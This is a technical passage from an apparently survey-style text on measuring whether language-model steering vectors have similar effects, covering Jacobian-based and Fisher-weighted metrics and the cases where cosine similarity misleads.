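This error is likely to grow with the number of blocks in between. In their cross-model tests, Murphy and Brostow compared each carried vector's side effects on other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. For unembedding vectors, the rank correlation was 0.68 in the middle and late layers but 0.44 to 0.48 at a fifth to a third of the model's depth. Vectors that accounted for the intervening layers still had correlations of 0.85 to 0.86 at those early depths. This is indirect evidence that the unembedding matrix alone is a poor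 guide to what a vector does in early layers.

### Jacobian-vector products at one context

The Jacobian J of the logits includes the later layers to first order. It has thousands of columns, but a comparison of two vectors needs only the products Ju and Jv. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes such a product in a single pass. One can also estimate it numerically:

Jv ≈ [z(h + εv) − z(h − εv)] / 2ε

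This takes two partial forward passes, starting at the steered layer, so comparing two vectors on one prompt takes four. Computing the whole Jacobian would take 4,096 products. *FishBack* used this method, with ε = 0.0001, because forward-mode differentiation conflicts with the fast attention code in 8-billion-parameter models.

The step must be large enough not to be rounded away. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values just above 1 are 0.008 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a coordinate of 1 changes nothing. Steps this small need 32-bit arithmetic.

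A Jacobian-vector product describes a single context, and the vectors may behave differently in others. After "The capital of France is", for example, two formality vectors may both have almost no effect because the next word is nearly certain. *FishBack* studied verb forms such as "run" and "runs" and kept only contexts where the three most probable next tokens were all forms from its word lists, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. Fewer than 1% of the text sequences it scanned qualified.

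### The Jacobian lens

Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts gives a single matrix for each layer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced this method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 and applied it to Claude models. Murphy and Brostow write the matrix for layer ℓ as

J_ℓ = average over texts and positions p of Σ_{p′ ≥ p} ∂h_{L,p′} / ∂h_{ℓ,p}

where h_L is the final activation before normalisation. The sum covers the current position and all later ones, because attention can carry a change forward. The predicted effect of v on token t is then u_t·(J_ℓ v), and the tokens with the highest values show which words v promotes. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

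Murphy and Brostow averaged over 256 passages of 128 tokens each for most of their models. With d = 4,096, the full matrix takes one backward pass per output coordinate per passage, or about a million in total, though the same passes can be used for every layer. Two vectors can be compared without the full matrix. Because derivatives are linear, one Jacobian-vector product per passage gives the first-order effect of adding a vector v at every position. One then sums the changes over positions and averages over passages. This takes 256 products per vector, so computing the full matrix saves computation only when comparing thousands of vectors.

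Averaging can cancel opposite effects. If v raises a logit by 2 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the averaged Jacobian predicts no effect, which is correct on average but wrong in every context. The problem is realistic, since Braun's steering vectors made the desired answer less likely on about a third of prompts. Summing over positions can hide effects in the same way if a vector promotes a word at one position and suppresses it at the next.

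Averaging the matrix JᵀJ instead of J avoids the cancellation, because squared effects cannot be negative. In the example, the average squared effect is 4. The simplest safeguard is to compute the similarity separately for each context and report how much it varies.

### Finite differences at the real dose

The most faithful method runs the model with the vector added at the strength it will have in use:

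Δz = z(h + αv) − z(h)

All the runs use the same text, so that the outputs at each position are comparable. Comparing two vectors takes three partial passes per prompt (one without steering and one with each vector), while numerical derivatives take four. A linear approximation therefore saves no compute when comparing two given vectors. Derivatives are more useful for questions about many vectors at once, such as which components of a vector are inert or which direction would have the fewest side effects.

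The table summarises the four methods. U is the matrix with the rows u_t.

| Method | Formula | Work for two vectors | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding projection | Uv | Two matrix-vector products, no prompts | Ignores the later blocks |
| Jacobian-vector product | Jv | Up to four partial passes per context | Does not carry over to other contexts |
| Jacobian lens | U J_ℓ v | 512 products over 256 passages | Opposite effects cancel |
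| Finite difference | z(h + αv) − z(h) | Three partial passes per prompt | Holds only at the tested dose |

### Weighting logit changes by probability

The plain cosine between two sets of logit changes is a poor measure of whether they have the same effect. First, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With three tokens, the changes (2, 0, 0) and (7, 5, 5) give identical probabilities, but their cosine is 0.70. Second, the cosine gives every token equal weight. Nearly all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are very improbable at any given position, but together they can dominate the cosine.

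Both problems disappear if one replaces the cosine with a correlation weighted by the model's own probabilities p. For logit changes a and b,

Fisher-weighted similarity = Cov_p(a, b) / √(Var_p(a) · Var_p(b))

The name comes from the Fisher information of the softmax function, which measures how fast a distribution changes as the logits change.

Suppose the three tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and two steering vectors change the logits by a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (2, 0, 3). Their plain cosine is 4/(2√13) = 0.55. For the weighted version, the average changes are 1.20 and 1.23, the covariance is 2.40 − 1.20 × 1.23 = 0.924, and the variances are 0.960 and 0.977. The weighted similarity is higher, at 0.924/√(0.960 × 0.977) = 0.95, because the vectors differ only in their effect on the third token, which has a probability of 0.01.

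Removing the constant without weighting by probability makes the comparison worse here. Subtracting the plain average from each set of changes lowers the cosine to 0.19, because the improbable token still counts as much as the others.

The weights come from the distribution before steering, so the weighted similarity can be misleading when a vector makes an improbable token likely. If b were (2, 0, 6), the weighted similarity would still be 0.84, but steering with b would raise the third token's probability to 46 per cent, while steering with a would lower it to 0.2 per cent. When steering is strong, it is safer to compute the probabilities each vector produces and measure the divergence between the two distributions.

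### The pullback Fisher metric

*FishBack* carries the same weighting back to the steered layer with the matrix

G = JᵀHJ

Here J is the Jacobian of the final activation, and H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows when tokens are drawn from the model's next-token distribution. With this G, effect similarity is the Fisher-weighted similarity of the first-order logit changes. Two vectors are equal under the metric if their difference changes the logits of all plausible tokens by the same amount. Adding a small δ causes a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½δᵀGδ.

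The paper uses G to design steering vectors. Let q be the direction in which the concept score rises fastest. Steering with the Euclidean metric follows q. The vector that achieves a given change in the score with the least divergence is instead proportional to G⁻¹q (or a regularised version if G has no inverse).

For example, let q = (1, 1), and let G have weights 9 and 1 on its diagonal. To raise the score by 1, the Euclidean method adds (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted divergence of 1.25. The other method adds (0.1, 0.9), with a predicted divergence of 0.45. The two vectors have a cosine of 0.78 and the same effect on the concept score, but the Euclidean one is predicted to disturb the output almost three times as much.

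In the experiments, solving for G⁻¹q sometimes gave a vector with little effect on the concept. *FishBack* therefore fixed the cosine with q at 0.5 in the 8-billion-parameter models and 0.3 in GPT-2 Small, and used G only to choose the rest of the direction. It steered until the target verb form reached a set share of the probability, between 0.3 and 0.9, and then measured the divergence on unrelated tokens. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's divergence to *FishBack*'s, so a value above 1 means *FishBack*'s divergence was typically lower. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers.

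| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean direction q | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Best of five published methods, chosen case by case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, only 3 of 36 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing. The Qwen figures also leave out many cases, because the ratio covers only those where both methods reached the target. The Euclidean direction reached it in 23 to 36 per cent of cases and *FishBack* in 68 to 75 per cent.

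These results show that the approximation is accurate enough to reduce side effects at practical doses. They are weaker evidence on whether G predicts how similar two vectors are, because *FishBack* did not test that. The method also minimises an estimate of the same divergence that the paper uses to score it, so the scores do not show that the generated text would be better.

The choice of contexts may also make the metric look more uneven than it usually is. In the larger models, G concentrated its weight on the equivalent of 3 to 6 directions out of 4,096. But *FishBack* selected contexts where three tokens held most of the probability, and H cannot have many active directions when few tokens are plausible. More directions should matter in open-ended text, where more tokens are plausible.

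### Metrics for paths between concepts

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares three metrics for whole paths through activation space. The flat metric is Euclidean. Under the density metric, a path is short if it stays close to the activations the model normally produces. The pullback metric measures, in Hellinger distance, how far the output distribution moves along the path. Hellinger distance is proportional to the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. For small changes, its square is about a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so this metric and *FishBack*'s give the same similarity between two short vectors if both metrics cover the same tokens.

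The paper tested these ideas on arithmetic with weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, it fitted one curve through the average activations for the possible answers and another through the average output distributions. It then compared the distances between answers in the two spaces.

| Task | Correlation for distance along the activation curve | Correlation for straight-line distance |
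|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they seem. Distance along a curve is the sum of the gaps between neighbouring answers. If the gaps are roughly even in both spaces, the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the answers come in the same order. Comparing straight-line distances in both spaces as well would be fairer.

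The steering results do not have this problem. In the paper, moving activations along a straight line from one answer to another made the probability jump between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any answer. Moving them along the curve made the probability pass through the intermediate answers in order. Both paths end at the same activation, so their final effects are the same, but their effects differ halfway, which a first-order comparison at the starting point cannot show.

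Oozeer and colleagues tested their learned approximation to the pullback metric on the same four tasks. The paths it produced ended with 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability on the target answer as the better baseline's. For weekdays and months, the outputs along the path were also closer to the model's ordinary outputs, by factors of 12 and 2.4. For letters and ages, which have 22 and 91 possible answers, they were further from the ordinary outputs than the baseline's were. An output-based metric is therefore not reliably better along the whole path, at least when an encoder has to approximate it.

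### The causal inner product

Kiho Park and colleagues' causal inner product is a cheaper alternative that uses only the unembedding matrix. Marinov and colleagues give it as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ_γ⁻¹ γ′

where γ and γ′ are differences between unembedding rows, such as "queen" minus "king", and Σ_γ is the covariance matrix of the rows over the whole vocabulary. Its purpose is to make concepts orthogonal if one can change without affecting the other, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to.

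The inner product also turns a readout direction γ into a steering vector, λ = Σ_γ⁻¹γ. Substituting this into the formula gives λᵀΣ_γλ′ for two steering vectors. This is *FishBack*'s metric with J set to the identity and every token given the same probability. Two steering vectors are therefore equal under the causal inner product, as they should be, if their projected logit changes differ only by a constant. For the three-token example, the causal inner product gives the same similarity of 0.19 found after subtracting plain averages. However, it doesn't account for the later blocks or the token probabilities.

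The Euclidean inner product between unembedding rows, like the one between probe weights, depends on the choice of coordinates. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective does not determine this inner product. They also use a simplified model of next-token prediction to argue that gradient descent still tends to make independent concepts nearly orthogonal. Plain cosines between unembedding differences may therefore be informative in practice.

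Marinov and colleagues computed the causal inner product between 28 language contrasts, such as English to French, in three models. Most pairs of contrasts without a shared language were nearly orthogonal. They note that rescaling a high-dimensional space by its covariance can by itself make directions nearly orthogonal, so they give more weight to the exceptions, which mostly involved related languages. Some exceptions seem to reflect spelling, since contrasts with German overlapped with capitalisation.

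Steering with the resulting vectors raised the log-odds of the target words steadily as the steering strength increased, but gave little control over the generated text. The experiments did not test whether the causal inner product predicts these effects better than the plain cosine, so its advantage for comparing steering vectors remains theoretical.

### How well linear predictions match real steering

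Murphy and Brostow test first-order predictions most directly. In 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, they steered toward 300 words, one at a time, at about half the model's depth. Each steering vector was the direction that most increases the word's logit according to the Jacobian lens. After subtracting the average change for each steering vector and for each candidate word, they compared the predicted pattern of changes across 1,500 candidate words, excluding the target, with the measured changes in log-probability.

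The average rank correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 with the words shuffled. This is good agreement for such a large dose, since each added vector was as long as a typical activation. A perpendicular vector of that length would turn the activation by 45 degrees. But with a correlation of 0.70, two vectors with the same predicted pattern could still act differently. The test covered only one dose and only single-word vectors.

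In 18 of the 19 models, the vectors made their target the most likely candidate for 92 to 100 per cent of the words. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, they did so for only 52 per cent of the words at that depth, but for 98.7 per cent about three-quarters of the way through the model. A linear prediction that works in one model may therefore fail at the same depth in another.

*FishBack* gives some reason to expect that directions stay accurate at larger doses than sizes do. It derives a maximum step length within which its estimate of the divergence is reliable. In a small synthetic model, the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times as long as this limit, yet the computed direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the best direction. The limit comes from a worst-case bound, so the estimate may still hold beyond it, and a synthetic model may be easier to approximate than a language model.

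Half the variance can be an inaccurate estimate of the divergence even in the three-token example. For the change (2, 0, 0), the estimate is 0.48 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.38 nats. For a change a tenth as large, the estimate is 0.0048 and the divergence is 0.0047.

One can check for nonlinearity by subtracting the vector in one more run. Suppose a logit is 5 without steering, 8 after adding αv and 4 after subtracting it. The logit rises by 3 in one run and falls by 1 in the other, whereas a linear response would give equal and opposite changes. Half the difference between the two steered logits, 2, estimates the linear part of the rise, and the remaining 1 comes from curvature. If curvature accounts for much of the effect, neither Jv nor a similarity based on it is reliable at that dose.

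### From the next token to a whole reply

A small change in next-token probabilities can have a large effect over a long reply. If steering raises the probability of an unwanted word from 0.1 to 1 per cent at every position, the divergence is only 0.007 nats per token. But over 200 tokens, if the positions are independent, the chance that the word appears at least once rises from 18 to 87 per cent. Fisher weighting gives this word little weight at any single position, so anyone concerned about a rare but serious output should track that output's probability separately.

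Conversely, Marinov and colleagues' steering vectors changed the log-odds of the next token but gave little control over the text. A reply also depends on the words the model has already written, which may shift it back toward the original language.

Next-token measurements can still be used to compare whole replies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over replies equals, by the chain rule, the expected sum of the next-token divergences along replies sampled from the first distribution. To compare steering vectors u and v, one can generate replies with u, run the model on the same replies with v, and add up the divergences at every position. This requires generating text but not grading it.

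The total divergence also limits how much any grade can differ, because by Pinsker's inequality, if the total is D nats, the probability that a reply has any given property differs between the two vectors by at most √(D/2). With D = 0.02, the share of replies that any classifier calls formal can differ by at most 10 percentage points. But 0.02 nats over a 200-token reply is an average of only 0.0001 nats per token, and few pairs of separately estimated vectors are likely to be that close. A larger divergence does not prove that the vectors differ in formality, since they may only lead the model to choose different words, so one still has to grade the replies.

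## When nearly parallel directions act differently

Two directions with a cosine near 1 can still give different results when used to detect a concept or steer a model. The model may respond strongly to the small component in which they differ, and at a cosine of 0.98 that can be enough to reverse a vector's effect. Two vectors can also have a high cosine because they share a large component that belongs to neither concept. In both cases, the difference between the vectors is the part to test.

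### The difference-vector test

If two unit vectors u and v have cosine c, their difference u − v has length √(2 − 2c). At a cosine of 0.98 this is 0.2, so at a dose of 20 the two interventions differ by a vector of length 4.

| Cosine | Length of u − v | Difference at dose 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 8.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.9 |

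In the Qwen1.5 coding experiment, a vector of length 7 was enough to make the model write code. The difference between two vectors of length 20 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would be longer than that.

A steering test runs the same prompts with no steering, 20u, 20v, 20(u − v) alone, and random vectors of length 4. Since 20u is 20v plus 20(u − v), any gap between the outputs under 20u and 20v is the effect of adding the difference to 20v. This gap determines whether the vectors are interchangeable. Comparing the difference alone with the random vectors shows whether it has an effect by itself. If that effect is too small to recognise, scaling the difference up to length 20 can show what it pushes the model toward, but an effect at length 20 does not mean that the difference matters at length 4.

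To test detection, one compares the spread of the texts' scores under u − v with the spread of their scores under v. Suppose v's scores have a standard deviation of 1, u − v has a length of 0.2, and the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the direction of u − v. The scores from u − v then have a standard deviation of 2, and the probes u and v will rank many texts differently. The spread is checked before the AUROC because a difference that separates the classes well changes almost no rankings if its scores have a standard deviation of 0.001.

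### A component common to all the vectors

Suppose two vectors share a component of length 7, and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 49/50, or 0.98, even though their individual components are unrelated. If the shared component has length 3 instead, the cosine similarity is 0.9.

Such vectors may well have similar effects at full length, because most of what they add is the same. But those similar effects are not evidence that the two concepts are the same.

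The usual cause is an uncentred mean, which is the average activation on texts with a concept, without any baseline subtracted. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) starts from such averages for emotions and notes that they mix emotion-specific features with general linguistic ones. Taking the difference between the means of two classes avoids most of this mixing, because whatever the classes share cancels. When there are many concepts without natural opposites, one can instead subtract the average over all concepts from each concept's mean. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) did this for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B.

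Centring should use many vectors, because with only a few it distorts their cosines. Centring just two vectors turns them into plus and minus half their difference, so their cosine becomes −1 whatever it was before. With K vectors, if the parts specific to each vector are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between any two after centring is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.2 for six concepts and about −0.006 for 171.

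*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) removes "generic emotionality" from emotion vectors in GloVe word-vector space by projecting out their average rather than subtracting it. Subtraction takes the same vector from each one, while projection removes everything along the average, including real differences in how emotional each concept is.

Some studies also project out the main principal components of neutral text. This does not replace centring, because principal components normally describe how texts differ from their average, and the projection can leave the average in place. In Hollowell's data, projecting after centring removed a further 18 per cent of the vectors' variance. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.98 and each has 18 per cent of its squared length in the neutral components, the cosine of what remains is still at least 0.975, so the neutral components could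 not account for the high cosine.

After removing a common component from concept vectors, one should check that each vector still identifies its own concept. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) scored 40 held-out stories per emotion with centred and projected vectors for 23 emotions. The correct emotion ranked 3.9 on average, against 12 by chance. The cleaned vectors therefore work, but without the rank for uncleaned vectors, the result does not show that cleaning helped. A common component might have made little difference to this test anyway because, unless the vectors are rescaled, it adds the same amount to every emotion's score for a given story.

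### Shared speakers and prompt formats

Two concept vectors can also look similar because they were computed from the same data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, then compared directions computed from one half of the speakers with directions computed from the other half. The paper estimates that about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from shared speaker identity. By that estimate, a pair with a cosine of 0.60 on separate speakers would have a cosine of about 0.9 on shared ones. The true share may be smaller, because using half as many speakers also makes each direction noisier, which lowers the cosine.

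Comparing the two halves also gives an estimate of how high the measured cosine between two emotions can be, given the noise. Across the halves, the anger direction had a cosine of only 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with the surprise direction. If the noise in the two halves is independent, the cosine between the underlying directions is the measured cosine between the emotions divided by the geometric mean of their self-similarities. Assuming that surprise has the same self-similarity as anger, this gives 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. Two nearly parallel directions can therefore have a measured cosine of only 0.60.

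These directions also failed to steer separately. Self-similarity exceeded similarity to the nearest other emotion by 0.05 for anger and 0.01 for happiness, and neither vector steered speech to its target emotion. For sadness the margin was 0.58, and the vector did steer speech to sadness. High similarity between directions with different labels was therefore a fair indication of how they functioned.

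A shared prompt format has the same effect as a shared speaker if it appears only in the positive examples. If one laboratory contrasts formal chats with plain web text, and another contrasts polite chats with the same web text, both vectors will contain the difference between chats and web text. Using the same format for the positive and negative examples removes that difference. Scherbakov and colleagues presented each story in five formats. In two of them, the prompt named both the concept and its opposite and was the same on both sides, so its contribution cancelled in the mean difference.

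In Qwen3-8B, vectors for the same concept from different formats had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, which Scherbakov and colleagues consider almost identical. Vectors from separate halves of the stories had a cosine of about 0.995. At a dose of 20, the vectors from two halves would differ by a vector of length 2, while vectors from different formats with a cosine of 0.92 would differ by one of length 8. The format therefore changes the direction more than sampling noise does, but only the difference-vector test can show whether the change matters.

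### A few very large coordinates

The cosine of two unit vectors is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ over all coordinates, so a few large coordinates can determine it. If two vectors both have 7 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 1, their cosine is 0.98, but it falls to 0 when the shared coordinate is removed.

Sorting the products uᵢvᵢ by size reveals such coordinates. If three coordinates out of 4,096 contribute 0.9 of a cosine of 0.98, the cosine mostly reflects those three. One can drop them or put all coordinates on a common scale by dividing each entry of a steering vector by the standard deviation of that coordinate's activations, or multiplying each probe weight by it. A coordinate that is large but constant across texts cancels in a mean difference, so this check matters most for uncentred means and for coordinates whose values differ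 between the classes.

A large coordinate is not necessarily inert, so before ignoring it one should check that steering or scoring without it gives the same results.

The dominant component may also be spread over many coordinates. In that case, one can sort the contributions by principal component instead. For instance, Sadeghi and Becker found an inert component in Gemma's mean differences. Two vectors that both contained it would look more alike than their effects are.

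### Two cases of one broader concept

Two specific concepts may belong to the same broader one. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, where the model agrees with a claim it can identify as false, with genuine agreement, where the claim is true. For each behaviour at each layer of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they computed a mean difference on each of nine datasets and took the main direction the nine differences shared.

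| Layers | Cosine | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | about 0.99 | Mainly agreement versus disagreement | No separate effects yet |
| About 25 | about 0.07 | The two kinds of agreement, AUROC above 0.97 | Each behaviour changes separately |

Separate steering effects first appeared around layer 20. They persisted after Vennemeyer and colleagues projected out the directions for the other behaviours, so the shared component did not produce them.

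Suppose the two vectors are a + s and a − s, where a is a shared agreement component and s is perpendicular to it. A cosine of 0.99 then means that s is 7 per cent as long as a, and a cosine of 0.07 means that s is 93 per cent as long. In the early layers both vectors are essentially vectors for agreement. Neither could distinguish the two kinds of agreement there, so this is not a case of nearly parallel vectors with different functions. But a cosine of 0.99 at one layer is no evidence that a model treats two behaviours alike at every layer.

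To detect a shared broader concept, one can estimate a direction for it from separate data, project it out of both vectors and compare the remainders. Here the remainders would be s and −s, so the cosine would change from 0.99 to −1. A remainder only 7 per cent as long as the part removed may be mostly noise, so one should first check that separate halves of the data give the same result. One can also hold the broader concept constant, here by testing only on replies that agree with the user.

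### Constructed and observed cases

The four-coordinate example constructed earlier shows that two vectors with a cosine of 0.98 can move an output in opposite directions while giving identical probe scores. Published measurements of such pairs in language models seem to be much rarer than those of pairs with a low cosine and similar effects. This may be because researchers who find a cosine of 0.98 have little incentive to test the vectors further. Braun reports pairs with a low cosine and similar effects, as do Venkatesh and Kurapath.

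The closest measured case comes from Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference. They do not give the cosines between neighbouring members, but the formula for the family sets a minimum. If the regularisation λ of one member is ρ times that of another, their components along each eigenvector of the within-class covariance differ by a factor between 1 and ρ, up to an overall scale. Kantorovich's inequality then gives

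cosine ≥ 2√ρ / (1 + ρ)

Neighbouring members in the main experiments differ by a factor of √10 in λ, so their cosine is at least 0.85.

For truthfulness in Llama, raising λ from τ to 10τ increased the steering effect from 0.21 to 0.74 of the mean difference's effect, while the AUROC fell only from 0.960 to 0.954. The steering effect grew by a factor of 3.5 over two steps, so at least one step must have multiplied it by 1.9 or more. Llama therefore has two truthfulness directions with a cosine of at least 0.85 that detect truthfulness about equally well, although one steers nearly twice as strongly at the same level of side effects. In Qwen, the corresponding factor is at least 1.8.

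This probably happens because both directions are far from the one that steers. The cosine between the probe end of the family and the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46. If only the component along the mean difference has an effect, a vector 74 degrees away from it has 28 per cent of the full effect, and a vector 60 degrees away has 50 per cent. These two vectors can be 14 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.97, yet one has 1.8 times the effect of the other. A high cosine between two vectors is therefore weaker evidence that they have similar effects when both have weak effects for their length.

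The same inequality applies to probes trained by ridge regression on the same activations. If the penalty is doubled, the new probe has a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the old one. Logistic regression has no such simple guarantee. Bajwa and Poesio compared a mean difference direction and a logistic-regression probe for deception, both averaged over tokens, and each had an AUROC above 0.95 on the AI Liar dataset. As they raised the steering coefficient from −2 to 2, their measure of whether the model perceived deception rose from −0.064 to 0.046 with the mean difference and fell from 0.087 to −0.087 with the probe. But these two kinds of direction are often far apart, as in Sadeghi and Becker's models, so the two directions here probably didn't have a high cosine similarity.

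Sparse autoencoder features can also be compared, because each has a decoder vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction of the activation when the feature is active. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and identified the most similar decoder vectors in nearby layers. Their cosine similarity to the original feature's vector and their steering effects both tended to fall with distance from layer 28. Because the layer changed along with the angle, the angle alone may not explain the weaker effects. Comparing two near-duplicate decoder vectors from the same layer would be a cleaner test.

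Vectors for related behaviours are usually not nearly parallel. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports mostly low cosines between vectors for five reasoning behaviours, such as backtracking and deduction, and concludes from steering that the behaviours involve different mechanisms. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 in Gemma-3 12B between vectors for three types of hint. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors for one type of hint from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had no effect on behaviour, so similarity between vectors is not evidence that steering with any of them works.

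A more direct way to search for such a pair would be to take a steering vector v that works and use gradient descent to train a second vector that has a cosine of at least 0.98 with v but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when added. Success would show that nearly parallel vectors can act differently in a real language model at the steering strength tested. Separately estimated vectors might not often differ in this way, because estimation error is not optimised to cancel an effect.
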